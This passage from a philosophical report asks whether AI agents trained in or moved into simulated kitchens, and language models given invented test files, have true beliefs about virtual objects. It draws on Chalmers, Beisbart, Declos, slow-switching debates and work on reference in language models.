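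The objection is even weaker for Agent A. Agent A's camera image represents the color of each point with a few numbers, and a camera in a physical kitchen would supply the same numbers. If grass has a hidden greenness, a robot on a real lawn may not have any beliefs about it either.

### Peacocke on circularity and pitch

Christopher Peacocke objects to the space role itself. Chalmers defines spatial properties partly as the ones that cause spatial experiences. Peacocke argues that a spatial experience is an experience of space, so the definition already relies on the idea of space.

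Chalmers replies that a spatial experience presents Edenic space, while ordinary space is whatever causes such experiences. Since Edenic and ordinary space differ, he isn't defining space in terms of itself. He adds that some circularity might not do much harm. We can recognize a spatial experience without a theory of space, and then investigate what causes it. In a simulation, the cause would be certain digital properties.

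One could also avoid the circle by leaving experience out and defining space only by motion and interaction. Peacocke's counterexample is an imagined two-dimensional world of sounds, where a sound can affect only sounds close to it in pitch. The sounds can also move through pitch, as hurricanes move across a map. Pitch then does what Chalmers says a dimension of space does in motion and interaction, but Peacocke insists that it is not one.

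Chalmers objects that Peacocke stipulates a world with only two spatial dimensions, which more or less assumes the conclusion. He suggests imagining that our experiences are the same as ever, but physicists discover that one of our own three dimensions consists of pitch. We would probably say that they had discovered something surprising about space, not that there were only two dimensions. That seems right. However, Chalmers admits that the case is less clear if pitch affects only motion and interaction, not spatial experience. This is the kind of case that matters for a machine without experience.

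### If the system has no experience

Nobody knows whether a system like Agent A has any experience. Some of the evidence that Summers and Arvan use against conscious simulations would also count against A being conscious. They argue that evidence increasingly suggests brains work as analog computers, which rely on continuous physical quantities, and that consciousness may require analog computation. If it does, no digital program is conscious, whether it is inside a simulation or connected to one from outside.

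Chalmers relies on experience both when he requires the right link between a simulation and its inhabitant and when he defines the space role. He doesn't work out whether the argument holds for an inhabitant that has beliefs but no experience, so the argument has to be extended to cover A.

Daniel Stoljar argued that Chalmers's views were inconsistent. Chalmers thinks we can coherently conceive of a zombie world, which is physically identical to ours but has no consciousness. Stoljar objected that if space is whatever causes spatial experiences, then a world without experiences has no space, and so can't be physically identical to ours. In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers replies that causing experiences is only part of the role space plays. Something in a zombie world still plays the part that concerns motion and interaction, and this is enough for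 it to count as space.

By the same reasoning, there can be space in A's kitchen even if nobody there is conscious. But this doesn't show that A has beliefs about that space. A can have such beliefs only if something connects it to the cup in the way that experience connects a person to a cup.

Perception and action are the obvious candidates. Chalmers says it doesn't matter that the envatted brain is in a dark room, because what matters is what a mind is connected to through its perceptual inputs and motor outputs. This explanation doesn't mention experience. For Agent A, the condition could be that moving the cup normally changes the image, which changes A's internal state, and that this state guides commands that can move the cup. A meets this condition, and a system doesn't need to be conscious to meet it.

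This link can do much of what Chalmers uses experience for. It connects A to only one of the hundred copies of the kitchen. It also helps with Newman's problem, since no arrangement of pebbles sends A images or responds to its commands. It may also avoid Peacocke's circle, because an engineer can describe A's internal states as patterns of activity in a network and find out what causes them without first calling them spatial.

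The pitch example is a harder test. Suppose a programmer gives every object in the kitchen a layer number. The number can change only gradually, and objects can collide only if their numbers are close. Layer number then has the same role in motion and interaction as Peacocke's pitch. But it doesn't affect the camera image, and A has no command that moves the arm from one layer to another. A's internal states for location therefore don't track layer number, and we have no reason to interpret A as having beliefs about a fourth dimension. If the image and the commands did depend on layer number in the way they depend on depth, it would be much more natural to call it a dimension of the space A lives in. So we can distinguish the two cases by the role layer number plays in perception and action, without appealing to experience.

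None of this proves that a functional link is enough to make a state be about something, and someone might hold that only experience can do that. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that one pervasive kind of aboutness depends on experience alone. If that were the only kind, an unconscious Agent A would have no beliefs about cups, true or false.

Horgan's objection to Chalmers therefore doesn't apply to an unconscious system. Horgan thinks an envatted brain is wrong about its surroundings because its experience acquaints it with spatial relations that nothing around it has. A system with no experience isn't acquainted with those relations and can't wrongly attribute them to its kitchen. If A does have experience, and that experience presents something like Edenic space, A is in the same position as a person in a matrix, and Chalmers's reply to Horgan applies to both.

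Helton (2023) argues that structuralism, even combined with a functionalist theory of mind, doesn't give us knowledge of other minds, such as whether other people in the kitchen have experience. Chalmers agrees that structure does little to rule out zombies, since he is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness.

### Creatures who would be right to be dualists

Agent A's beliefs about itself are a special case because the mind-body hypothesis is true of it. The hypothesis is also true of the creatures Chalmers imagined in 1990, which evolve until they are intelligent enough to do science. They discover the laws of their physics and suppose that these laws also explain their own behavior. But when they look for the mechanism, they find an empty box inside their heads, and the usual kind of physical causation breaks down around their heads. They conclude that their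 minds are not part of the physical world, and Chalmers says they are correct.

The physics of Agent A's kitchen is incomplete, because the function f needs A's action to compute the next state, and that action comes from outside the kitchen. A scientist in the kitchen who knew f and the whole of s_t could work out where a falling cup would land, but not what the robot's arm would do next, because nothing in the kitchen determines it.

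The designers could hide this gap. Chalmers discusses a matrix where each simulated body has a simulated brain that matches the brain in the vat. If the two brains start in the same state and always receive the same input, they will produce the same output, leaving chance aside. The designers could then let either brain control the body, or average their outputs, without changing the person's behavior.

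Suppose they put a simulated computer in the robot's chest and ran a copy of A's network on it, but ignored its output. If A opened the chest, it would find a machine that seemed to make all of A's decisions, and would probably conclude that its thinking happened there. That conclusion would be false, though A could still be right about the chest, the computer and everything else in the kitchen. But if computation is enough for a mind, the copy would be a second thinker with the same belief, and its belief would be true.

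## Virtual objects: digital things, fictions or nothing

If Chalmers is right about structure, something in the simulator can make Agent A's belief about the cup true, but it is less clear what. A virtual object is what a system in a simulation seems to perceive and act on, such as the cup that A lifts off the table. Philosophers who agree about how the computer works still disagree about whether it contains any virtual objects. Most of them are writing about people who know they are wearing headsets.

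### Three accounts of the cup

Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, defends digitalism, the view that virtual objects are real digital objects. A digital object is roughly a data structure, an organized collection of bits physically stored as, for example, high and low voltages in a computer's circuits. His earlier argument covered perfect, lifelong simulations, and here he extends it to temporary and imperfect ones. His main argument is based on what virtual objects can cause. A virtual cup can knock over a virtual spoon and change what a user sees. Chalmers argues that only digital objects really have these powers, so the cup must be a digital object.

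According to fictionalism, the cup exists only in a fiction. McDonnell and Wildman (2020) defend a version based on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, explains the theory with Walton's example of children in a wood who agree that tree stumps count as bears. The number of stumps determines how many bears there are in the game, though there are no real bears in the wood. Walton calls the stumps props. In virtual reality, the props might be the images on the display or the processes in the hardware. Users imagine a cup, and the props determine where they should imagine it.

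Eliminativists hold that there is no cup, only a computer and the images it produces. This is the easy answer from the start of the report. Fictionalists mostly agree about what exists, but they can also explain why a player who says the cup is on the table gets something right that a player who says it is in the sink gets wrong.

Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, grants for the sake of argument that objects in a perfect and permanent simulation are real, and defends fictionalism only for virtual worlds that people visit. Chalmers holds that virtual objects in such worlds exist, have causal powers, don't depend on anyone's mind and need not be illusions, although a virtual car is usually not a genuine car. Koch replies that all this is also true of people acting out *The Lord of the Rings* in a park. The actors exist and affect one another, and nobody has to be fooled. He then parodies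 the argument from causal powers by reasoning that Gandalf and Frodo can affect each other, that only the actors really have those powers, and that the actors must therefore be Gandalf and Frodo.

The parody shows that the argument about causes is weak on its own, because a fictionalist won't grant that the cup has any powers. But we can tell that the actor isn't Gandalf because the actor doesn't fit a book's description of Gandalf, whereas every description of cups that Agent A has had came from the simulator.

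The accounts assign these truth values to the belief that the cup is on the table:

| Account | Agent A, which learned everything in the simulator | Agent C, switched over from physical kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Digitalism | True | False: the object is real, but it is not the kind of thing C means by "cup" |
| McDonnell and Wildman's fictionalism | Not literally true, but true in the fiction if there is one | Not literally true, but true in the fiction if there is one |
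| Koch's fictionalism | True, if A's simulation counts as permanent | Not literally true |
| Eliminativism | Not true | Not true |

If digitalism is right, A's belief has an object, but the belief is true only if A's "cup" also refers to digital cups, as it would if reference shifts inside a simulation. Some entries say "not true" instead of "false" because a belief about nothing may be neither true nor false.

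None of the accounts makes C's belief literally true, so the choice between them matters mainly for A. They still disagree about what kind of mistake C makes. Digitalists say that C misclassifies a real object, while eliminativists say that there is no object for C to misclassify.

A digitalist might try to defend C by arguing that a virtual cup is a cup. Chalmers says in *Le virtuel et le réel*, the French translation of the same lectures, that a virtual library is plausibly a library, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. Grabarczyk (2024), in *What Is Real in Virtual Reality?*, compares virtual objects to toys that can become good enough to count as the real thing. A virtual clock that shows the right time is a clock. A virtual gun can hit only virtual targets, so most people would call it a toy. A virtual cup seems closer to the gun, because it can't hold coffee that anyone outside the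 simulator could drink.

### What the physics engine stores

The part of a simulator that computes how things move is called a physics engine. A typical engine might keep the following information about the cup:

- three numbers for its position and four for its orientation
- its speed and spin
- its mass, say 0.3 kilograms
- a mesh, which is a list of small triangles that the graphics program uses to draw it
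- a simpler shape, such as a cylinder, that the engine uses to detect collisions
- a number for how slippery it is

The contact rules are separate code that applies to every object in the kitchen and specifies what happens when two collision shapes touch.

Suppose the engine moves time forward in steps of 0.002 seconds. In one step, gravity would give the cup a downward speed of 9.8 × 0.002 = 0.0196 meters per second. But the engine detects that the cup's collision shape is touching the tabletop, so it applies an upward force of 0.3 × 9.8 = 2.94 newtons, which cancels the cup's weight and keeps it in place. For a digitalist, this is roughly what makes it true that the cup is on the table. If a programmer deleted the contact rule, the next image would look almost the same, but the cup would already be sinking into the tabletop.

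Beisbart points out that if a simulator treats a table only as a rigid body, there is no answer to what the table is made of. Agent A can still be right that the table holds things up, but if it also believed that the table was wooden, nothing in the simulator would make that belief true.

The image can also suggest objects that the engine doesn't contain. Fraser (2024), in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, describes a bottle of vodka in the virtual reality game *Half-Life: Alyx*. The liquid sloshes convincingly when the player tilts the bottle, but the effect comes from a shader, a small program that changes how the bottle's surface looks. Fraser expects Chalmers to say that the vodka is the shader, but objects that other shaders make bottles shiny and nobody thinks the shine is an object. If the coffee in A's cup were a shader effect, A would be wrong to believe that it could pour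 the coffee out.

### Which bits are the cup?

The cup is hard to locate in the computer's memory. The numbers for its position may be in one list with those for every other object. Six cups in the cupboard may share one mesh. Each time the simulator draws an image, it may copy some of the numbers to a graphics chip, so the cup's position is briefly stored in two places. One could say that the cup is only the numbers unique to it, or that it also includes the shared mesh, or both copies of its position.

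Beisbart thinks this is a serious problem for digitalism. A computer usually has only a few processors, and none is reserved for one simulated object. At most, some aspect of the computer's overall state corresponds to the cup, and he thinks it is a category mistake to call an object an aspect of a state. He adds that the correspondence depends on conventions about what the hardware's states stand for. A purely physical description of the computer would not include anything shaped like a cup or otherwise set apart as an object.

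According to Fraser, Chalmers replies that physical objects can also change what they are made of. A tornado consists of different air from one moment to the next, and a wave of different water. Similarly, a digital object can move from one set of circuits to another. Declos (2024), in *Virtual Properties*, notes that digitalism can also take a weaker form, on which the virtual cup depends on a data structure without being identical to it, much as a statue depends on its clay.

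Quantum physics extends the comparison, because it gives no exact list of the particles in a china cup. An electron near the surface generally has no exact position, and its wave function fades out gradually past the edge of the cup. Electrons are also so alike that there may be no fact about which of them belong to the cup and which to the air. We don't normally conclude from this that there are no china cups. It would be odd to demand more precision for a simulated cup than for a physical one, so a digitalist doesn't have to say exactly which bits are the cup.

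This is a good answer to the complaint that the cup has no clear boundary. It doesn't address Beisbart's point about conventions, since a china cup is a lump that one can find without a manual. But an engineer could in principle find the simulated cup without a manual too, by changing one voltage at a time to see which changes move the cup in A's image, and by checking which voltages change when A closes its gripper. The results would not depend on what anyone had decided the voltages stood for.

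Fraser raises a harder case for the digitalist. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario grows taller when he touches a mushroom. Suppose the program does this by replacing one data structure with an entirely different one. Players count the small Mario and the tall Mario as one character because, in the story, he grew. If a taller twin had replaced him in the story, they would count two. Fraser can't think of a physical object that survives the replacement of all its parts at once, and he concludes that virtual objects depend on us more than physical objects do. In his view, computer states ground virtual objects, but social practices help determine which ones there are.

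A kitchen simulator could easily do the same thing. When A fills the cup, the program might delete the empty cup and create a full one in the same place. A would presumably take it to be the cup it was just holding, and no story specifies whether it is the same cup. So some of A's beliefs about which objects persist over time are in doubt, but A can still be right that there is now a full cup on the table.

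### Simulated galaxies and imaginary pebbles

Beisbart's best-known objection starts with a girl called Tina, who asks for a cat for Christmas and gets a headset that shows her a virtual one. Her parents tell her that, according to Chalmers, she now has a real virtual cat. Tina replies that her father, who helps scientists run simulations, must then work with real virtual galaxies every day.

In a simulation of galaxy formation, a computer tracks particles of dark matter as gravity pulls them into clumps, some of which the scientists call galaxies. Beisbart argues that if a virtual cat exists, so do these galaxies. They appear on a screen instead of in a headset, but astronomers also look at real galaxies on screens. The scientists usually can't intervene once the program is running, but Chalmers's arguments for the existence of virtual objects don't rely on intervention. Scientific models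 are often extremely simplified, but so are many objects in virtual worlds. A digitalist therefore seems committed to a vast number of extra objects, including levers without mass and particles without size.

The problem is worse for calculations that nobody thinks of as simulations. A computer can estimate the area of a shape by picking random points and counting how many land inside it. We could describe this as someone throwing pebbles. If the pebbles exist, we can create new objects by telling stories about any calculation. If they don't, then whether virtual objects exist depends on how people think about a program, which Beisbart finds weird. He prefers to say that the cat and the galaxies belong to imagined systems, and that the computer produces descriptions of them. Other things being equal, he says, we should choose the theory with fewer entities.

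The number of objects shouldn't worry a digitalist much. Everyone agrees that the voltages exist, and Fraser, who rejects digitalism, accepts that data structures exist too, partly because computer science uses them to explain what computers do. The controversial step is calling a data structure a galaxy or a cat. A digitalist interested in Agent A needs to take that step only for A's kitchen, where A's use of "cup" gives a reason to call something a cup. The galaxy simulation may contain a data structure that nobody has reason to call a galaxy.

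Beisbart considers restricting the objects to those that someone perceives, but rejects this as a kind of idealism because things would then exist only while somebody was looking. But on the view just described, the data structure exists whether or not A is looking, and A's history explains only why it counts as a cup. The pebbles are also less of a problem on this view, because redescribing the program would not change which numbers affect A's image or which ones change when A pushes something.

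### Virtual red and virtual round

Suppose that the virtual cup looks red. No data structure is red, so if the cup is red, it can't be a data structure. Chalmers's solution is that the cup and the data structure are both only virtually red, meaning that they produce reddish experiences in the conditions that are normal for virtual reality.

Declos defends virtual properties and gives a more general definition. An object x is virtually F in an environment E if and only if

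(i) x produces an F-like experience when someone perceives it in the conditions normal for E, or
(ii) x has a role in E like the role that being F has outside E.

Declos adds the second clause partly because Alyssa Ney had objected that roundness is a matter of geometry, not of how things look. Chalmers had already suggested that virtual solidity could simply be resistance to virtual penetration. The second clause also lets the definition cover Agent A, which may have no experiences. For A, the cup is virtually round if it rolls when lying on its side.

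The two clauses of Declos's definition can conflict, however. To save time, a programmer might give the cup a round mesh but a collision shape with eight flat sides. The cup would look round to a human visitor but come to rest on a flat side when it rolled. By the definition, it would be both virtually round and virtually octagonal. That may be the right description of such an odd object, but it means we can't check a belief about shape until we know whether the believer's concept is tied to looks or to movement. Agent A's concept is probably tied to both.

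Declos also answers several objections to virtual properties:

- **Scope.** Manuel Rebuschi doubts that every property comes with its own kind of experience. A virtual dog may attack a virtual cat, but there may be no special experience of dog-attacking-cat. Declos replies that roles are often enough. A virtual door is a movable barrier to an enclosed space, and killing in a game may consist of inflicting a certain number of damage points.
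- **Too many properties.** A roll of film isn't square, but it produces squarish experiences in a projector. Schuppert argues that Chalmers should therefore accept filmic squareness, and then another kind of squareness for each new technology. Declos answers that a photographic film shows the ordinary properties of whatever was in front of the camera, and that the green dinosaur in *Toy Story* is a picture that is green in the ordinary way. He leaves open whether other technologies might cause trouble.
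- **Massive error.** Someone who sees a virtual tomato and later a physical stop sign will think that they are the same color. Schuppert points out that, on Chalmers's theory, this is a mistake. Declos replies that experienced users learn to see virtual colors as virtual. They know, for instance, that a programmer could change them.

The reply about experienced users doesn't help Agent C, which doesn't know that anyone has switched its input. If C takes the simulated cup to be the same color as one it used to wash, it is wrong about the color as well as the cup. The same applies to everything else in the room. Agent A has never seen anything that was red in the ordinary sense, so it can't confuse simulated red with ordinary red.

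Rebuschi also asks how the theory can distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square, since both scenes produce reddish, bluish, roundish and squarish experiences. Declos answers that virtual properties always belong to particular virtual objects. That seems right, but it assumes that virtual objects exist, so virtual colors can't independently support digitalism. Beisbart makes a similar complaint about Chalmers, who describes virtual objects mainly through their virtual properties.

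### Make-believe without imagination

Fictionalism was designed for people who know they are playing, and it doesn't always fit even them. Fraser observes that most *Tetris* players don't seem to imagine anything. They just watch blocks move and try to fit them together. Grabarczyk points out that a child who talks into a banana has to pretend it is a phone, while two children in adjacent rooms don't need to pretend if their toy phones transmit their voices. He thinks most virtual objects are like the working toy phones, because their makers have worked hard to leave nothing for the user to imagine.

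Agent A's case is even less like make-believe. Unlike the children in the wood, who agreed to treat the stumps as bears and could stop at any time, A never agreed to treat the cup as a cup and can't switch to treating it as something else. Its training never required it to distinguish a cup from a pretend cup.

A fictionalist could say that the fiction belongs to the people who built the kitchen and meant it to depict a kitchen with cups in it. In their fiction, it would be true that the cup is on the table. But A isn't taking part in their make-believe, so this doesn't explain what A gets right when it looks for the cup on the table. For A, fictionalism would differ from eliminativism only by adding a claim about the designers' intentions.

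Beisbart thinks that digitalism and fictionalism are not very far apart in the human case. A player who says that the cup is on the table may be saying something literally false to convey something true about the computer, that it is in a state that puts the cup on the table according to the rules of the fiction. The facts about the computer that make this correct are the ones Chalmers relies on. The two views are much further apart for Agent A, because A doesn't know any rules and isn't using its belief to convey something else.

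Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, regards virtual objects as fictional for a different reason, which is that they always implement their source material selectively. A virtual car leaves out much of what a car is, so a driver has good reason to deny that it is a car. Agent C could say the same of the simulated cup if it knew about the switch. But Agent A has no source material. Its idea of a cup came from things exactly like the simulated cup, so from its point of view the cup leaves nothing out.

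Koch's version allows for this difference, since he calls virtual cars and drinks fake only where there is an outside world to compare them with. It is less clear whether Agent A's simulation counts as permanent. A has never been anywhere else, but an engineer could connect it to a physical robot tomorrow. It would be strange if that possibility alone made A's present belief false, so the answer probably depends on A's history up to now.

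Agent B is a better candidate for fictionalism because it can role-play. If B knows that the kitchen is simulated, it may treat the simulated cup as a prop, as a human player does. Its statement that the cup is on the table could then be a correct move in a game.

According to Grabarczyk, the fictionalists McDonnell and Wildman allow an exception to their view. If an object in virtual reality represents only itself, they accept that it can be a digital object and that no make-believe is needed. They think such cases are rare, because a user who recognizes that a virtual car is modeled on real cars will use it to represent one. Agent A can't recognize that its cup is modeled on anything. If the exception depends on how the user treats the object rather than on what its designers intended, then it covers A's cup, and McDonnell and Wildman could accept that A is looking at a digital object.

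## Where a system's concepts were formed

Agents A and C may be looking at the same digital cup, but on Chalmers's view only A is right that it is a cup. They receive the same image, so the difference must come from their pasts. Chalmers says that a thinker's conception of the world is anchored to the reality in which the thinker has spent most of their life. A concept is anchored when the environment in which the thinker acquired and used it fixes what it is about.

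### Two opposite mistakes

Chalmers describes a gambler who entered a simulation only yesterday and wrongly believes they are in Las Vegas. Most of the gambler's older beliefs, such as that there is water in the oceans, are still true. Only the beliefs formed by looking around the simulation are false. Chalmers thinks dreaming is similar, since someone who is dreaming right now may be wrong about where they are but right about much else.

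Chalmers considers a person who came into existence this morning, with a lifetime of false memories, in a simulation that also began this morning. He compares this to Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the physical world began only recently, with the fossils and everyone's memories already in place. The person remembers a childhood that never happened, so many of their beliefs about the past are false. But if they believe that there is a table in front of them, Chalmers thinks they are probably right.

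The gambler lived in the outer world for years before the simulation started, and that settled what the gambler's concepts were about. The new person has only ever lived in the simulation, so there is no reason to think their concept of a table is about tables outside it.

This explanation leaves a puzzle, because on the first morning the new person has hardly any history with simulated tables either. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers describes several theories of what makes a mental state represent one thing and not another. In teleological theories, this depends on what the state correlated with while the thinker's species was evolving, or while the thinker was learning. Informational theories give more weight to the current environment. The simplest teleological theory, based only on the past, can explain the gambler's mistake, but it implies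 that the new person's thoughts are about nothing. The simplest informational theory, based only on the present, implies that the new person is right, but it seems to imply that the gambler is right too.

Chalmers's account of kind terms suggests a solution. He says we think of water or hair roughly as whatever actually plays a certain role or has a certain appearance. Physical things have nearly always played those roles in the gambler's life, whereas only digital things have played them in the new person's life, even if that life is an hour old.

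The language agents in Smallville resemble the new person. The designers started each agent with a short biography, and according to John's, he has known the couple next door for a few years. If John has beliefs at all, he is right that the couple live next door, but he is wrong that he has known them for years, because the town had no past on the first day.

### Slow switching

If the gambler stayed in the simulation for the rest of their life, the belief about Las Vegas might eventually become true. Philosophers have studied this possibility since the late 1980s, when Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian discussed a sequel to Twin Earth. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, secret agents move Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. When he wakes up and asks for water, his word still refers to H2O. But he keeps using the word around XYZ,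 and with people who have always meant XYZ by it. Eventually he means XYZ too, without noticing the change.

Nobody knows exactly how long this switch takes. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, imagines pointing at some XYZ and saying "That's water", which is false on the first day and true after several years. Jane Heal gives a reason the switch is hard to date, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*. If someone asked Oscar in the first few days what he meant by "water", he might mention both last week's bath and the glass in front of him, which contain different liquids. Heal suggests that the meaning of a word for a kind of thing depends on samples that the speaker remembers, can recognize again and uses as a standard for what else the word applies to. On her view, the switch is complete when samples from the new planet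 have replaced the old ones as the standard.

Peter Ludlow thinks switches are common. According to *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, he argues that, on an externalist view, someone who joins a group of speakers who use a word differently may start to think different thoughts without ever realizing it.

It is also unclear what happens to the old concept. Oscar might lose it, or keep it alongside the new one. His word "water" might come to cover both liquids, or there might be no fact about which one he means. Gibbons thinks that Oscar keeps both concepts, because contact with a new substance could easily give him a concept, but it is hard to see how it could take one away. When Oscar remembers how salty the water was on his first swim in the ocean, he still seems to be thinking about H2O.

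Someone who keeps both concepts of water after a slow switch could reason invalidly and be unable to discover it by reflection. Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* gives an example about the singer Luciano Pavarotti. The person reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti once floated on water, and that Pavarotti therefore got wet. The argument is invalid if the first premise is about XYZ and the second is about H2O. Michael Tye avoids the problem by arguing that each switch replaces the old concept, so the two never coexist. Burge accepts that they coexist but argues that memory carries the older concept into the reasoning, so the thinker uses one concept throughout.

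A robot could make the same mistake with practical results. Suppose Agent C has been in the simulated kitchen long enough to form a second concept of a cup. It remembers from its physical kitchens that cups break when they fall, takes the thing in its gripper to be a cup, and concludes that it will break if dropped. If nobody programmed the simulated cups to break, the conclusion is false, and C can't find the error by checking its logic.

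### Agent C, and Agent A in a physical kitchen

On the day of the switch, Agent C is in the gambler's position. Its most clearly false beliefs are about particular things. Suppose the simulation copies a scan of C's own workplace, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests. C believes that it is at its usual table and that its usual cup is there. Those beliefs are about one table and one cup in the outer world, just as the gambler's belief is about one city. If somebody has put the physical cup in the dishwasher, C is wrong about where it is. If the cup is on the physical table, C may be right, but only by luck.

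C's belief that there is some cup on some table is less clearly false. "Cup" may apply to anything that does what cups do, since C has only ever gripped, filled and carried cups. But C also learned its concepts of gripping and filling in physical kitchens. If those concepts are about physical gripping and physical liquid, nothing in the simulator does what C expects a cup to do, so this belief is false too.

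C still gets some things right about what it sees. Chalmers thinks our most basic semantically neutral concepts include "cause", "object", "property" and "two", as well as mental concepts. Such concepts don't depend on where a thinker learned them. If C sees two cups and knocks one over, it may be wrong that they are cups but right that there are two objects and that it caused one to change. An eliminativist about virtual objects would deny even this.

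These mistakes don't show that C reasons badly. Boghossian says that a brain recently and secretly put in a vat would be rational to keep believing that its surroundings are normal, and irrational to suddenly decide that it was in a vat, even though deciding this would make more of its beliefs true. C has similarly good grounds for its false beliefs, at least until something in the image looks wrong.

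How soon C's concepts would switch probably depends on how C learns, not on how many years it spends in the simulator. Heal's suggestion requires C to remember new samples and use them as its standard. Many robot policies don't learn while they are running, and some keep no memory from one trial to the next. If C is like this, it could spend ten years in the simulator without acquiring a new standard, and its beliefs about cups would still be false. But if its developers trained it on simulated input, its concepts could change within days, because a simulator can run thousands of kitchens at once.

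Training could also remove the old concept. Gibbons finds it hard to see how contact with new things could do this to a person, but neural networks often lose earlier abilities when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tye's view that the new concept replaces the old one may therefore suit some machines better than people. If developers mixed physical and simulated input throughout training, the most natural interpretation would be that C's "cup" covers both kinds, so C's belief would be true in either kitchen.

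Anchoring is harder to accept for Agent A. Suppose an engineer connects A to a physical robot without telling A. A sees a china cup on a wooden table and believes that the cup is on the table. If A's "cup" refers to the digital things it learned about, this belief is false for the same reason as C's. Developers often train robots in simulation for use in physical kitchens, and it sounds strange to say that such a robot is mostly wrong about the first real kitchen it enters.

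One response is to accept the result, which is less strange than it sounds because A may still find the cup, lift it and fill it, and the gambler may still do well at the simulated casino. The other is to say that A's "cup" always applied to anything that behaves in the right way, digital or not. But then C's "cup" may apply just as widely, and C's beliefs about cups in general would be true in the simulator. I see no good reason to treat the two agents differently.

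### What a language model inherits

Agent B learned the word "cup" from text. It never saw or held a cup in training, but the people who wrote the text had, and this may be enough for its word to refer to cups. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, sets out and criticizes an argument for this kind of view by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. They think a word's reference may depend on its natural history, meaning the causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and the thing itself. They point out that a language model's input consists of words that already have such histories.

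In one of their examples, Luke reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. (Gödel proved it.) When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, although he knows nothing true about him. If Luke can refer to Peano that easily, a language model might be able to as well.

The more closely B's words are connected to our world, the less likely they are to refer to the simulated objects it handles. If B inherits the human meaning of "cup", its word refers to physical cups, and its belief that the cup is on the table in the simulated kitchen is as false as C's.

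Ostertag makes two objections to the argument. First, natural history alone can't explain why "water" refers to water and not to oxygen, because people learned to use the word around H2O, and wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen. Second, on Saul Kripke's account, anyone who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, so language models can't pick up names this way if they have no intentions.

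The first objection is a problem for any theory that relies on natural history alone, but it may not matter much for B. "Water" already referred to H2O before anyone trained a language model, and B only has to take over that reference. The second objection matters more because it is about what taking over a word requires. Ostertag allows that someone could answer it by showing that models have the right intentions, or by denying that speakers need them. An interpretationist could try the first answer, since B's behavior makes good sense if B means by "cup" what its users mean.

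Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a model's words could refer even if it has no intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, and so does every printed copy of it. The name would still refer to him in a copy made by accident, such as when a loose page blows into a broken photocopier. A language model differs from a photocopier because it writes new sentences. But Lederman and Mahowald argue that it takes its individual words from human text and combines them in a way that depends on that text making sense, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They argue that this is enough for its new sentences to inherit their meaning from that text.

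Others think a language model inherits nothing of the kind. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) argue that language models, like Putnam's envatted brains, can't connect symbols to things in the real world. To illustrate this, they had two sessions of GPT-4 talk to each other about the hot weather. The sessions were soon exchanging little except thanks and good wishes. This is weak evidence about reference, since two polite people talking about real weather can end up doing the same.

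Agent B also differs from Putnam's brains in an important way, because people who had seen cups wrote most of what B learned from, whereas nobody outside the simulation ever taught the brains a word. Agent A resembles Putnam's brains much more closely. B is more like someone who has read thousands of books about a country but never been there. Such a person would probably misunderstand many things about the country, but their mistaken beliefs would still be about that country.

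### Names for new things

Inheritance can't explain every word that B uses. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no human text could have mentioned them.

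Perhaps people supply the missing reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find problems with all of them:

- People give feedback during training. But models without this training can probably do the task well enough for their names to refer too.
- The model's creators intend its words to mean something. But another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and its words would seem to refer equally well.
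- The user who wrote the prompt intends the new name to refer. But a program that produces random prompts might produce this one by chance.
- Readers give the name its reference by understanding it. They consider this the most promising reply, but it risks giving a meaning to marks that the wind happens to leave in the sand.

They argue that the problem has a simple solution if the model itself has beliefs and intentions, as interpretationists may accept.

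Suppose Agent B starts to call one chipped cup in the simulated kitchen "Admiral". No cup in the outer world has that name, and B uses it to keep track of one thing it picks up, fills and puts away. If there are virtual objects, "Admiral" refers to one of them, while B's old word "cup" still refers to things outside the simulator. B may then be right that Admiral is the thing it moved this morning but wrong that Admiral is a cup.

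### An invented company's files

Developers often test language models on office work, and much of the input is text. Suppose a tester invents a company called Tallowmere Shipping and gives B access to its files, which are 40 emails, a staff list and a spreadsheet of 212 invoices. A program updates the files when B changes them, and a short script answers any email to the finance director, Ines Calder. One of the 40 emails says a storm closed the port of Rotterdam on March 3, which never happened. B takes all of this to be real.

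| What B believes | What the belief is about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices usually say when payment is due | The outer world in general | True |
| Rotterdam is a port in the Netherlands | A named real thing | True |
| A storm closed the port of Rotterdam on March 3 | A named real thing | False |
| The spreadsheet has 212 rows | An item found only in the test | True |
| Tallowmere owes 18,200 euros on invoice 4471 | An item found only in the test | Not true |
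| Ines Calder wants B to pay the invoice today | An item found only in the test | Not true |

B's general beliefs are safe for the same reason as the gambler's belief about the oceans. They came from human writing about actual invoices, and the test doesn't change what they are about. They can still be wrong, for example if the writing was out of date.

B's beliefs about named real things depend on where B got the information. "Rotterdam" in B's thoughts refers to the Dutch city, so the email's claims about the port are false. Someone who had lived their whole life in a simulation that included a Rotterdam could be right about a storm there, because their word would refer to the simulated city.

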